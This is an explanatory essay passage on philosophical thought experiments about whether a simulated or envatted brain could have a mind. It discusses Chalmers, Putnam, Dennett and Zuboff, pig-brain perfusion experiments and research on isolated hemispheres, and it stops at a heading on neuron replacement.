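# Brains in vats and simulated brains: thought experiments about whether a simulation of a brain could have a mind

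## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Philosophers use thought experiments about simulated brains to ask what it takes to have a mind. A living human brain has one, but it is an open question whether a process that goes through the same changes as the brain, in another material or inside a computer, would have one.

In the simplest version of the thought experiment, a computer stores numbers for the position, motion and charge of every particle in one person's brain. A program uses the laws of physics to calculate what the particles would do over the next tiny fraction of a second, replaces the old numbers with the new ones, and repeats. If the living brain would have remembered a holiday and then registered a burnt finger, the stored numbers change in ways that match both events. The question is whether anything in the computer thinks about the holiday or feels pain from the burn.

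Nobody can build such a machine, but it interests philosophers because it keeps so much of the human brain the same. David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, based his argument for conscious machines on a slightly less detailed version in his book *Reality+* (2022). In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes the set-up before attacking it. The program copies every neuron, every supporting cell, the electrochemical interactions between them and the blood flow. Chalmers chose this machine because it is as close to a human brain as a digital system can get. People reasoning about it can start from their own consciousness, the one case they are sure of, without a complete theory of which systems are conscious. Also, if even one digital system were conscious, being digital would not rule out consciousness.

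Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith both treat the question as unsettled. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) leans towards yes but calls the opposing biological views serious possibilities. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) gives a 10% chance that roughly humanlike experience can arise in a simulated being.

### A simulated world and a simulated brain

The word "simulation" covers two different situations: a biological brain can receive its inputs from a computed world, or the brain itself can be part of what the computer computes. Chalmers separates them in Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, an excerpt from *Reality+*. In the film *The Matrix*, Neo's biological body and brain lie in a pod, and a computer elsewhere supplies everything he sees and touches. Chalmers calls such a being a biosim. Most of the characters in Daniel Galouye's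 novel *Simulacron-3* (1964) are pure sims. They have no body outside the simulation, and the program computes their brains as well as their surroundings.

Only the second situation raises the question about the computer. Neo's experience is no great puzzle, since he has the same kind of brain as anyone else and the machine only supplies its input. Chalmers uses biosims for this reason when he wants to discuss knowledge of the outside world and leave consciousness for later. Someone can therefore find *The Matrix* believable without accepting that a program could feel.

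A brain and its environment can also be simulated independently of each other. A simulated brain could run on a computer inside a robot and receive its inputs from real cameras on a street. Below, a "simulated environment" is a computed world that supplies inputs to some brain, and a "simulated brain" is a process whose stored values track the states of a brain. A "pure simulation" has both and includes no biological brain.

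### Feeling something and thinking about something

"Does it have a mind?" also covers more than one question. One is whether the system has phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is something it is like, for the system itself, to be in a state. The phrase "something it is like" goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. The neuroscientist Anil Seth starts from this definition in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, adding that it probably feels like something to be a bat but probably not to be a stone. A conscious state need not involve emotion and can be as simple as seeing a patch of grey.

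An intentional state is a mental state that is about something. "Intentional" is a technical term here and does not mean "on purpose". The belief that it will rain is about rain, and a desire for coffee is about coffee. Unlike a plain ache, such states can be true or false of the world, or satisfied or frustrated by it.

A case can settle whether a system has experiences without settling what its thoughts are about, or vice versa. If a brain has spent its whole existence in a vat, wired to a computer, most people will grant that it has experiences. It is much less clear what its "tree" thoughts refer to, since it has been in contact only with the computer and never with a tree. Conversely, some philosophers would count a system's inner state as a belief about rain if rain causes it and it leads the system to fetch an umbrella, but this leaves open whether the system feels the wet. So a critic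 can accept that a simulated brain has beliefs but deny that it feels pain, and an argument that it has beliefs may not show that it feels pain.

A third notion, access consciousness, sits between them and causes confusion. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness. A state is access conscious when its information is available across the system for reasoning, speech and the control of action. An accurate simulated brain connected to a loudspeaker would say that its finger hurts and would plan around the injury. That would be good evidence of access consciousness, but the report alone would not establish whether the simulated brain feels any pain.

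### Simulating, duplicating, realising

An engineer wants to know whether a bridge will survive a gale. She writes a program that uses numbers to represent the tension in each cable and the load on each tower, and changes them as wind would change the forces. This program is a simulation of the bridge. If her firm built a second bridge to the same plan and in the same steel, it would be a duplicate, which traffic could cross, unlike the simulation.

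Realising is a wider notion than duplicating. To realise an organisation is to actually have it, rather than to represent it. Both bridges have a deck that hangs from cables, which pull on towers. A footbridge of rope and timber may have that arrangement too, and so realise the same organisation without being a duplicate. The engineer's program only represents the organisation, since it contains a number for the tension in a cable but no cable.

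The difference between a simulation and the real thing is obvious for bridges, because people know what they want a bridge to do. Philosophers disagree about whether a running simulation of a brain only represents the brain's activity or also has it. Godfrey-Smith thinks that a computer stepping from one stored value to the next only represents the brain's large-scale electrical rhythms, and that a mind would need a real version of them, with the right relations between the parts. Chalmers answers that the parts of a working computer really act on one another, so at some level of abstraction the machine has the brain's pattern of activity as well as representing it.

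### Functionalism, its computational form, and the biological view

Functionalism is the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, whatever fills that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of nerve activity may fill this role. If something made of silicon filled it in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain.

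Functionalists define mental states together, by their effects on one another as well as on behaviour. This avoids a problem with behaviourism, an older view that tied each mental state directly to behaviour. On that view, believing it will rain meant being disposed to take an umbrella. But a person who likes getting wet may believe it will rain and still leave the umbrella at home.

Computational functionalism is the stronger claim that performing the right computation is enough for a mind. Early functionalists such as Hilary Putnam pictured the mind as a machine with a table of rules, each of the form "if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it goes into state S′ and produces output O". On this view, any hardware that follows the table has those states. One can be a functionalist but reject computational functionalism. Seth points to digestion and the circulation of blood, which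 are functions that the body doesn't perform by calculating. Consciousness might be a similar function, requiring a particular material or exact timing in continuous physical processes. A functionalist who rejects the computational claim need not say that the machine in the opening example feels anything.

Substrate independence is the claim that the same mental states can occur in many different materials, though hardly anyone means all materials. Seth prefers the term "substrate flexibility", meaning that some materials other than carbon-based tissue might work. Godfrey-Smith also treats this as a matter of degree, and thinks there is not much flexibility. Computational functionalism implies some flexibility, since many materials can carry out a computation. Flexibility could also hold without computational functionalism, because a mind might be possible in two or three materials for reasons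 unrelated to computing.

The biological view is that consciousness depends on properties of living matter that a digital computer lacks. Seth defends a version in which only living systems, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. He does not insist that life be made of carbon. A hard question for the view is which properties consciousness depends on. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of those Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. The view as stated concerns consciousness, so a person could hold it about pain and still be a functionalist about beliefs.

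### What a system would have done

A system's counterfactual structure is what it would have done if its inputs or states had been different. For example, a machine described by Putnam's table of rules may use only a few lines of the table in a given run, but the unused lines are still true of it because it would have followed one of them if the input had been different.

A recording has no such unused lines. A film of a thermostat over one evening shows the heating go on at seven and off at nine. If someone lights a fire in the room where the film is playing, the filmed heating still goes on at seven. The film matches the thermostat in everything that happened, but not in what would have happened if the thermostat's room had been warmer. Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, summarises the book's position that a physical system computes only if it has the right causal and counterfactual structure,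 which rules out films and lucky coincidences. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) draws a related distinction. A static description of a brain, a movie of one, and a device that reproduces only its outward behaviour may all lack a mind, but this leaves open whether a system with the brain's inner causal organisation would lack one too.

Unlike a film, the computer in the opening example responds to changes. If someone changes the numbers that stand for a signal in the optic nerve, the later numbers change as the brain's later states would have. A computational functionalist will think this nearly decides whether the simulation could have a mind, while a defender of the biological view will think it shows only that the program is a good model.

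Several of these disputes rest on the question of which level of abstraction matters for consciousness. Chalmers says this is his real disagreement with Godfrey-Smith, and Chandaria and colleagues organise the whole field around it. A brain can be described by its outward behaviour, the computations it performs, its inner causal structure, its life as an organism, or its interactions with its surroundings. Theories of consciousness differ over which of these descriptions must stay true of a system for it to remain conscious.

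### The series of cases

The cases below start from a living brain in a living person and change one main feature at a time.

- A brain in a vat: the source of the inputs. A machine supplies the signals that a body and its surroundings used to supply.
- A copied brain: the history. The matter and its arrangement are the same, but the brain did not grow up.
- A scattered brain: the distance between the neurons. They still exchange the same signals, by radio.
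- A brain with artificial neurons: the material of the parts.
- A brain worked by people, water pipes or pencil and paper: the kind of mechanism that does each neuron's work.
- A brain simulated particle by particle: the scale of the rules. The program has variables for particles and none for neurons or thoughts.
- A brain simulated together with its universe: the surroundings. Everything the brain interacts with is now part of the same computation.

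Some cases don't quite fit their labels because they change more than one thing. Simulating a brain with pencil and paper, for instance, would also slow it down enormously, so if a reader balks at that case, it helps to ask whether the objection is to the pencil and paper or to the slowness.

Someone who holds that the person at the start of the series feels pain and that the simulation at the end feels nothing has to say which changes mattered, whether the feeling was lost at one step or over several. A person who thinks a mind needs a body will object at the vat. Godfrey-Smith will object when the neurons are replaced. Someone else may accept artificial neurons and object only once written or stored numbers replace working parts. These sceptics agree about the last case but about little else, so a reply to one may not answer the others. The series can also be used to identify objections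 that prove too much. Anyone who denies the simulated brain a mind purely because it has no body must say the same of the living brain in the vat.

Small differences between neighbouring cases can add up to a large one, so the list is not a proof by small steps. Each minute of an evening is almost as light as the one before, but midnight is still dark. In Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, Chalmers thinks consciousness would most plausibly survive if chips that do the same job gradually replaced neurons. Godfrey-Smith expects each replacement to change the timing and the behaviour slightly, and he expects these changes to add up: "First a little, then a lot."

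Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that compensate for each other's loss. Suppose either of two cables can hold up a bridge alone. An inspector who cuts the first, sees the bridge stand, repairs the cable and then cuts the second will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Similarly, a mind could survive the loss of either its material or its surroundings, but not the loss of both.

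People who devise thought experiments can also stipulate whatever they like. Seth objects that we learn little about the actual world by imagining things the laws of nature probably rule out, such as a silicon brain that matches a living one in every respect that matters. His objection is stronger against artificial neurons, because it is disputed whether a different material could do exactly the same job at all. It is weaker against the brain in a vat, which seems to be difficult mainly as a matter of engineering.

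## A brain kept alive in a vat

In the first case in the series, surgeons remove a person's brain intact and float it in a tank of fluid. A pump sends oxygenated blood, or some substitute, through its arteries and carries away waste. Electrodes connect to the cut ends of the nerves that used to run to the eyes, ears, skin and muscles. A computer simulates a body and its environment and calculates what signals that body's eyes and skin would send, and the electrodes deliver them.

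The computer must also respond to the brain. When the brain sends the signals that would have turned its head to the left, the computer turns the simulated head and adjusts the signals in the optic nerve to match. Otherwise the experience would be like watching a film, and the brain would soon notice that it couldn't look away. If everything works, things seem to the brain just as they would have in the skull.

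In the *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes supposed that a powerful demon was deceiving him about everything he seemed to see and touch, and asked what he could still be certain of. Gilbert Harman, in *Thought* (1973), replaced the demon with a brain surgeon and a computer. Hilary Putnam, who also compared minds to machines that follow a table of rules, made the brain in a vat famous in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), where he argued that the doubt it raises is self-refuting.

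Philosophers devised the brain-in-a-vat case to raise sceptical doubts about the external world. I can't tell whether I am a brain in a vat, the sceptic argues, and if I were one I would have no hands, so I don't know that I have hands. The sceptic has to stipulate that the brain has ordinary experiences, because if it felt nothing, anyone who could feel the chair under them would know that they weren't a brain in a vat. The example's fame is therefore no evidence that a real brain in a vat would have any experiences.

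Other philosophers have used the vat to make a claim about the mind itself. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, quote Thomas Metzinger's view that a suitably stimulated brain in a vat could have exactly the kind of experience his reader is having. According to Ned Block, the orthodox view is that the minimum needed for an experience lies entirely within the brain. The main reason to believe this is that the body seems to affect experience only by affecting the brain. Blocking a nerve with an anaesthetic stops a burnt finger from hurting, and some people feel pain in a leg they have lost. If electrodes delivered the signals that the finger used to send, it is hard to see why the pain would be missing.

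If the brain in the vat thinks and feels, then artificial inputs don't prevent a brain from having a mind. Critics of simulated brains therefore can't argue that these lack minds just because their inputs come from a computer. But the brain in the vat, like Neo's in *The Matrix*, is living tissue, so someone who holds the biological view can accept that it has a mind and still deny that any simulation does.

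### What its thoughts are about

Putnam's argument concerns reference, the relation between a word or thought and the thing it is about. A monkey hitting typewriter keys at random might type out *Hamlet*, but it wouldn't be referring to the play, because it has never had anything to do with it. Putnam thought that a brain that had always been in a vat would be in a similar position with respect to brains and vats. His argument can be set out like this:

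1. A thinker's word refers to a kind of thing only if the thinker has the right sort of causal contact with things of that kind.
2. A brain that has always been in a vat has this sort of contact only with what the computer produces. It is a brain and it sits in a vat, but its use of the words "brain" and "vat" is a response to simulated brains and simulated vats.
3. So its words "brain" and "vat" do not refer to real brains and real vats.
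4. So when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is not true. It is not a simulated brain in a simulated vat, and its words can't refer to anything else.
5. When someone who is not a brain in a vat thinks "I am a brain in a vat", that thought is false too.
6. So nobody who has always been in their present situation can truly think "I am a brain in a vat".

The argument does not cover a brain that someone put in a vat last night. That brain learned its words among real brains and vats, so it could correctly think that it was now in a vat. Anthony Brueckner pointed out another gap, which is that line 6 is about a sentence, while the sceptic asked about the world. To conclude "I am not a brain in a vat", the thinker must add that this sentence, as he uses it, is true only if he is not a brain in a vat. But a brain in a vat could go through the same words and mean something different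 by them, so the sceptic can ask how the thinker knows which language he is speaking.

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, avoids the argument by using a different word, "envatted", for a being whose cognitive system gets its inputs from an artificial simulation of a world and sends its outputs to it. The word "brain" may get its meaning from samples in the speaker's surroundings, as "water" does, but "envatted" describes an arrangement that could exist in any surroundings, so an envatted being can correctly think "I am envatted". This seems right as long as words such as "simulation" and "input" also keep their meaning from one world to another, which is plausible for words that describe what a thing does. The sceptic can then restate the doubt by asking whether we are envatted.

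None of these moves bears on whether the brain has a mind. In line 4, the brain is thinking something, and the dispute is only over what that thought is about. A brain whose words referred to nothing could still have a headache, and Putnam's argument gives no reason to treat a simulated brain differently.

### Whether its beliefs are true

From the outside the brain seems badly deceived. It believes that it is walking in the sun in Tucson when it is floating in a dark laboratory somewhere else. Chalmers argues that if it has always been envatted, most of its beliefs are true. He starts with three claims about the world that have nothing to do with vats:

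- Physical processes rest on computation, so that beneath electrons and quarks there is a level of bits.
- Beings outside physical space and time created the physical world.
- Our minds are outside physical space and time, and exchange inputs and outputs with it.

Any of these claims could be true without making ordinary beliefs false. If physicists discovered that electrons were made of bits, there would still be electrons and tables, just as there were still tables after quantum mechanics. Many religious people believe something like the second claim, and Descartes believed something like the third, but none of them concluded that they had no hands. Chalmers combines the three claims and adds that the creators designed the underlying computation as a simulation of a world. He argues that this combination is the same as the situation of someone who has always been envatted, and since tables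 and hands would still exist if the combination were true, they also exist for the envatted person.

One objection is that a simulation of a table is not a table. Chalmers replies that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could turn out to be what underlies real physics, and that it makes no difference how the computation is carried out or whether anybody intended it as a simulation. He also requires the computation to be connected in the right way to the thinker's experiences. If nobody is hooked up to it, he is willing to call it just a simulation.

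The envatted being's words then refer to things made of bits. In *The Matrix*, Neo's physical body is bald, but when he thinks "I have hair", he is thinking of what he has always known as hair, and he does have some. Putnam reached a similar conclusion from his causal theory of reference. Chalmers thinks that argument is too weak, because a causal connection doesn't guarantee that a word refers to anything. Chemists who talked about phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, had observed real fires, but phlogiston didn't exist.

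Whether a person's beliefs in a simulation are true can depend on his history. Suppose someone born in Sydney lived an ordinary life until yesterday, when he was secretly put into a simulation. If he now believes that he is in a Las Vegas casino, he is wrong, because his idea of Las Vegas comes from the city outside the simulation. His belief that he was born in Sydney is still true. Two brains could therefore receive the same signals and have the same experiences today, even though only one is right about where it is.

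The weakest point in the argument is the claim that tables would still exist if we discovered that everything is made of bits. Someone who thinks that a table must fill a region of space in some more basic way will say that in a world of bits there only seem to be tables. On that view most of the envatted brain's beliefs are false, but it still has beliefs, so whether they are true is a separate question from whether it has a mind.

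In his notes to the paper, Chalmers points out that the simulated body needs something inside its skull, or simulated doctors who opened it would find it empty. The natural solution is to simulate a brain there too. If it starts in the same state as the brain in the vat and receives the same inputs, their states will continue to match, barring chance events. If the right computation is enough for a mind, there may be two minds with matching experiences. If John Searle and other critics of that view are right, only the brain in the vat has a mind. Chalmers does not take a side in the paper.

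### Whether a good enough vat is a body

Thompson and Cosmelli think philosophers have made the vat sound too easy to build. They defend the "enactive" view that consciousness is a process by which a whole organism regulates its own life while dealing with its surroundings. Like Daniel Dennett in *Consciousness Explained*, they ask what someone would have to build to make a brain in a vat, rather than whether one is conceivable.

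The vat would first have to keep the brain alive. Blood flow in a living brain rises wherever neurons become more active, and the vat would have to match this from moment to moment while keeping oxygen, glucose, salts and proteins within narrow limits. No operator could set the levels in advance, because the brain's needs depend on its own activity, so the brain would have to help regulate the machinery that keeps it alive.

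The second job is to stimulate the brain. A device would have to drive every fibre of the optic nerve and keep up with the brain's commands to move its eyes. Each signal would also disturb the chemical balance maintained by the life support, and the system would have to correct this at once. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the best and probably the only way to meet these demands is to give the brain artificial sense organs and limbs that it can control. They therefore propose, as the default hypothesis, that any vat that worked would be a substitute body, and that the supposed brain in a vat would be an embodied agent in the world.

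Thompson and Cosmelli also discuss an older dispute about whether the brain's inputs could be copied exactly. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio suspected that a brain with imitation bodily inputs would have "some mind", but doubted that it would have a normal one. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro argued that if the inputs are exactly the same, the brain should work normally, and if they can't be the same, the thought experiment can't be set up. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that identical inputs would not guarantee identical brain states. The brain is very sensitive to small differences in its starting state, and most of its inputs result from its own earlier activity, so an exact match over time is probably impossible. They leave open whether a rougher match could still support a conscious creature.

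However, a brain in a vat does not seem to need to match its embodied twin exactly to have a mind. A person's brain would also have gone through different states if she had slept badly or taken another route to work, and nobody thinks she would then have lacked a mind. The difficulty of matching inputs is a much stronger reason to doubt that the brain in the vat would have the same experiences as its twin than to doubt that it would have any experiences.

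The claim about substitute bodies is also compatible with the brain having a mind. Thompson and Cosmelli say that such a body need not be made of the same stuff as ours, provided its organisation is similar enough. So a person could lose every part of their original body except the brain, have pumps and electronics replace the rest, and remain conscious. Most people who think a brain in a vat would have a mind believe exactly this, and can readily call the apparatus a body.

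Philosophers still disagree about whether the brain needs real sense organs and limbs or whether simulated ones would do. Those who think it needs real ones argue that the brain must control its own stimulation through a continuous loop. But a simulated arm that responded to the brain's commands quickly enough would also complete the loop. Thompson and Cosmelli cite Dennett's point that the necessary calculations would overwhelm even the fastest computer. If so, nobody can build the vat, but this limit on computing power gives no reason to think that a brain that did receive the signals would feel nothing.

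Thompson and Cosmelli do deny a mind to a different brain, a freestanding one that Block imagined coming together by chance from drifting particles and happening to be in the right state for an experience. They doubt that such a brain could hold together, and they see no reason to think it would be conscious if it did. They argue that it wouldn't be experiencing anything, just as a stomach outside a body wouldn't be digesting even if it went through its usual sequence of internal states.

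An isolated, empty stomach isn't digesting because digestion is the breaking down of food, and there isn't any. The comparison assumes that pain is likewise defined by something outside the brain, which is far from obvious. Dreams suggest that experience can continue with very little input from the senses, but they don't refute the enactive view, because the dreamer still has a living body. In any case, the brain in the vat has constant life support and a steady exchange of signals, so the conclusion about Block's brain doesn't apply to it.

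Thompson and Cosmelli have a stronger argument, which distinguishes being conscious at all from being conscious of a particular thing. Researchers looking for the brain activity behind experience often compare, say, seeing a face with seeing a house, in subjects who are awake throughout. Such experiments can show which activity changes what a person sees, but they can't show that this activity would be enough to make something conscious. Wakefulness also depends on structures deep in the brain that help to regulate the body and interact closely with hormones and the immune system. So, for all anyone knows, a conscious creature may need more than neurons.

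Andy Clark argues that the brain alone could be enough for experience. He suggests that experience may depend on groups of neurons firing within a few milliseconds of each other, and that signals passing out through the body and back are too slow to take part. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that light passes through the eye faster than the brain can build up coordinated activity, and that Clark's fast processes might explain changes in what we experience but not the slower background of being awake. The second reply matters more for the vat, because even if Clark is right about timing, the brain could still need the body to keep it in a condition where fast processes produce experience.

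That still doesn't show that the body is part of what makes up an experience, rather than something that keeps the brain working. Thompson and Cosmelli accept the philosopher Susan Hurley's point that experience might depend only on brain states even if nobody could separate the brain from the body well enough to explain experience by brain states alone. Their argument is mainly about how scientists should explain consciousness. It also gives anyone imagining a simulated brain a good reason to include more than the neurons, since glial cells (the brain's supporting cells), hormones and immune cells may matter too. The later dispute about metabolism is partly about whether simulated versions of these would be enough.

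### Pig brains outside the body

Researchers have maintained some functions in pig brains outside the body, though nobody has kept a human brain in a vat. Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019), in *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, built a system called BrainEx that pumps fluid through a brain in pulses at body temperature. The fluid contains haemoglobin to carry oxygen and substances to protect tissue, but no blood cells. According to ScienceAlert, the team obtained 32 brains from a food processing facility, so no pig died for the experiment.

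The team connected brains to the BrainEx system four hours after death and ran it for six hours. For comparison, they gave a second group of brains a control fluid, left a third untreated for the same ten hours, and flushed a fourth one hour after death. In the BrainEx group, fluid reached the small vessels, fewer cells died, and the tissue used oxygen and glucose. A drug that widens blood vessels increased the flow, and immune-like responses returned in the glial cells. In the brains given the control fluid, flow had stopped by the end of the six hours and the tissue was badly damaged.

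The researchers also found spontaneous activity at synapses, the junctions between neurons. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, an ethics paper about such experiments, points out that this came from a small number of neurons studied in vitro. Electrodes monitoring the whole brains detected no organised electrical activity at any point. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that the team was ready to use anaesthetics and cooling to stop organised activity if it appeared.

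These brains had life support but no simulated environment, and they showed no sign of the large-scale activity that goes with being awake. They are good evidence that brain cells can work outside a body, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a mind can. Four hours without circulation could have caused damage that the system couldn't repair, so we can't conclude that the lack of a body caused the lack of large-scale activity.

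A later experiment supports this caution. In *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) perfused isolated pig brains with a fluid based on whole blood after only about 10 to 14 minutes without circulation, and they did record electrical activity from the cortex. They compared ten brains, five of which were connected to a circuit that included a working liver. Those five had less swelling and damage after six hours, and better electrical activity, even though they had gone without circulation about four minutes longer on average.

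Thompson and Cosmelli might welcome this result, since the vat worked better once it contained more of a body. But the liver could have helped just by keeping neurons healthy, much as oxygen does, which would leave open whether it contributes to experience in any other way. Electrical activity is also far from proof of experience, since brains under deep anaesthesia produce it too.

### Hemispheres cut off inside the skull

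Surgeons sometimes isolate a large part of a living human brain. In a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, they cut the connections between a diseased hemisphere and the rest of the nervous system so that seizures can't spread. They leave the hemisphere in place with its blood supply. The patient wakes up and talks, using the other hemisphere. The isolated hemisphere receives almost no sensory input, apart from smell in some cases, and it can't control any muscles or report anything.

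Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked in *Are there islands of awareness?* (2020) whether brain tissue in this condition could have experiences. An island of awareness would be a conscious system with no sensory input and no means of expression. It might have something like dreams without anyone knowing. Other candidates include brains kept alive outside the skull, like the pigs' brains, and organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory.

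Bayne, Seth and Massimini later joined a study that looked for such islands with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings from ten awake children before and after surgery. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large region at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The second recordings were made between about 7 and 35 months after the operation. The researchers compared the children's recordings with those from 44 children without neurological abnormalities, both awake and asleep.

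They mainly measured how steeply EEG power falls from slow rhythms to fast ones. A steep fall is typical of deep sleep and anaesthesia. After surgery, the fall became steeper in the isolated cortex of all ten children, with an average between the comparison children's averages for the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements). The connected hemisphere still looked awake. But the isolated cortex was not in ordinary sleep. Its slow waves were smaller and longer than a sleeper's, and it lacked spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain.

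Colombo and colleagues take this as provisional support for absent or reduced awareness. Large slow waves occur when cortical neurons stop firing, which interrupts the complex exchanges that many researchers think consciousness requires. But the link between slow waves and unconsciousness is imperfect. People woken from non-REM sleep report a dream 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the study, and people with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, can be conscious despite strong slow waves. The cortex was also diseased before the operation, and its activity already looked slightly slowed, though much less than afterwards.

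Brain scans give a more hopeful picture. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, studied two children and found activity in the isolated hemisphere resembling that of patients in a minimally conscious state. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after the operation and could analyse the isolated hemisphere in eight. They looked for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people remember, anticipate or daydream. Activity in these regions still rose and fell together in the isolated hemispheres, but its usual opposition to activity in certain other regions was weaker.

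Bauer and colleagues regard this network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, so they don't claim to have found an island of awareness. They note that its internal connections break down when people lose consciousness, so the survival of those connections here would be a mild sign of awareness. Colombo and colleagues give this sign less weight because such networks can persist under general anaesthesia, in deep sleep and in coma. The EEG is probably the better guide for now because it looks so unlike that of a waking brain, but neither method can rule out a faint or dreamlike experience.

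Even a firm answer about whether isolated hemispheres are conscious would not apply directly to a brain in a vat. The connected hemispheres also lost their links to the opposite side, but their EEG did not slow significantly, so Colombo and colleagues attribute the isolated hemispheres' slow waves mainly to the loss of signals from the thalamus and other deep structures. A whole brain in a vat would keep those structures and also receive artificial signals from a simulated body. If isolated hemispheres are unconscious, that may be because cortex needs the rest of the brain. If one were conscious, Thompson and Cosmelli could point out that a living body was still supplying its blood.

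As a further test, Colombo and colleagues suggest stimulating the isolated cortex with magnetic pulses and recording how it responds. This method can detect consciousness even when slow waves are strong. A complex response would be the best evidence yet for an island of awareness, though researchers would have to assume that such a response also indicates consciousness in an isolated hemisphere, which can't report any experience to confirm it.

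## A brain copied, scattered or replaced neuron by neuron

A brain in a vat has lost its body but is still a whole, living brain. In the next cases, the brain is replaced or taken apart.

### A computer copy that takes turns with the brain

Dennett (1978), in *Where Am I?*, tells a comic story about being separated from his brain. The Pentagon asks him to recover a warhead stuck a mile under Tulsa, Oklahoma. Its radiation harms only brain tissue, so surgeons in Houston move his brain to a vat and connect it by radio to the cut nerves in his skull. They describe this as stretching the nerves. His body then walks around without a brain, and it seems to him that he is wherever his eyes are.

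The narrator loses that body on the mission. After about a year he wakes up with a new one and goes to see his brain. He turns off the transmitter that carries the brain's signals to the body. This had made him faint when he tried it before, but now nothing happens. The project director explains that before the mission the technicians built a computer duplicate of his brain, called Hubert, with the same information-processing structure and speed. They fed both the same incoming signals, and for weeks the outputs were identical. A master switch now determines which of them controls the body. The narrator can flip it in the middle of a sentence and keep talking without interruption until he finishes it.

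The narrator's report that he notices no difference doesn't show that Hubert feels anything. If Hubert has the brain's functional structure, the body will say this under Hubert's control either way. Dennett also has the narrator admit that the matching outputs didn't prove that the technicians had copied this structure, just as two calculators can give the same answers and work differently inside. So Dennett assumes both that Hubert has the brain's functional structure and that this structure is enough for a mind.

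At the end, the narrator is giving a lecture. He flips the switch, and someone else starts speaking through his mouth, greatly relieved. Two weeks earlier the brain and the computer had drifted slightly out of step, and the difference had grown. Whichever of them lacked control had been trapped since then, feeling everything the body felt and hearing it speak, but unable to control what it said. The switch has no labels, so neither speaker knows which of them is Hubert, the computer. A reader who sympathises with both has therefore already attributed a mind to a program. This is a clever way to reveal the reader's intuitions, but it isn't evidence that they are right, because Hubert would have made the same speech on gaining control even if it had experienced nothing during those two weeks.

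Copying the brain in Dennett's story would be harder than the technicians suggest, because drugs and hormones reach a brain through its blood supply, not along its nerves. The narrator can drink as much as he likes without getting drunk because the alcohol never reaches Houston, and when his sprained wrist hurts badly, he has to ask the staff there to put codeine in the vat. To stay in step with the brain, Hubert would have to calculate the codeine's effects as well as respond to nerve signals.

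### Neurons in separate baths

While Dennett stretches the nerves between brain and body, Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) stretches the connections inside the brain and then removes them. In the story, scientists keep a young man's brain in a bath and use electrodes to produce the patterns of activity that go with pleasant experiences. One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The scientists consider running a tiny wire from each severed neuron to its former partner.

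One of them, Cassander, wonders whether an experience might require the hemispheres to be close together. His colleagues ask how the brain could register the distance, and add that the two halves would report the same fun as before if a mouth were attached. They drop the plan only because signals sent between the halves by wire or radio would take slightly longer, while activity elsewhere kept its normal pace.

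Up to this point, the brain would keep its organisation if the signals arrived on time. Each neuron would still fire in response to other neurons, and it is hard to see why a gap between them would matter. Since the neurons are still alive, even someone who holds the biological view could accept that the experience continues.

Next, a scientist named Bert proposes an "impulse programmer", which plays to each hemisphere the signals it would have received from the other, on a schedule prepared in advance. No signals have to travel between the halves, so there is no delay, but the two halves no longer have any causal effect on each other. The scientists treat this as one more harmless change and see no need to run the two halves even on the same day. Over the next ten centuries, their successors divide the brain further, until every neuron has its own bath and attendant and fires only when its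 program triggers it.

An attendant called Spoilar then works out what their assumptions imply. They already accept that one neuron can replace another of the same type. If a neuron's location and connections don't matter, one neuron can stand in for all the others of its type, and if timing doesn't matter either, it needs to fire only once. One firing of each type of neuron would then be enough for every possible experience. The neurons in the attendants' own heads provide these firings all the time, so the project is pointless. Spoilar's own experiences might also consist of unconnected firings like these, in which case they give him no reason to believe in brains and neurons. But his only reason for thinking that firings produce experience was what people had learned about brains and neurons.

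The best step to reject in this reasoning is the impulse programmer. Neurons that fire on a schedule, like the film of the thermostat, match what the brain did but not what it would have done had something been different. If one misfired, the rest would still fire on schedule. A functionalist who requires the parts to affect one another can therefore accept the radio links and reject the schedule. Requiring the right timing, as the attendants do, isn't enough, because neurons can fire in the right order by prior arrangement without affecting one another.

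The scientists' mistake is easy to make because their experiment looks like an extension of the brain in a vat. If a brain works normally whether its inputs come from eyes or electrodes, half a brain should work normally whether its inputs come from the other half or a tape. That may be true, and each hemisphere might go on having some experience of its own. But electrodes on the optic nerve leave the connections among the brain's parts as they were, whereas the tape replaces some of them. If a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, replacing those connections removes the reason to think that the two halves share one experience.

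### Replacing neurons with chips

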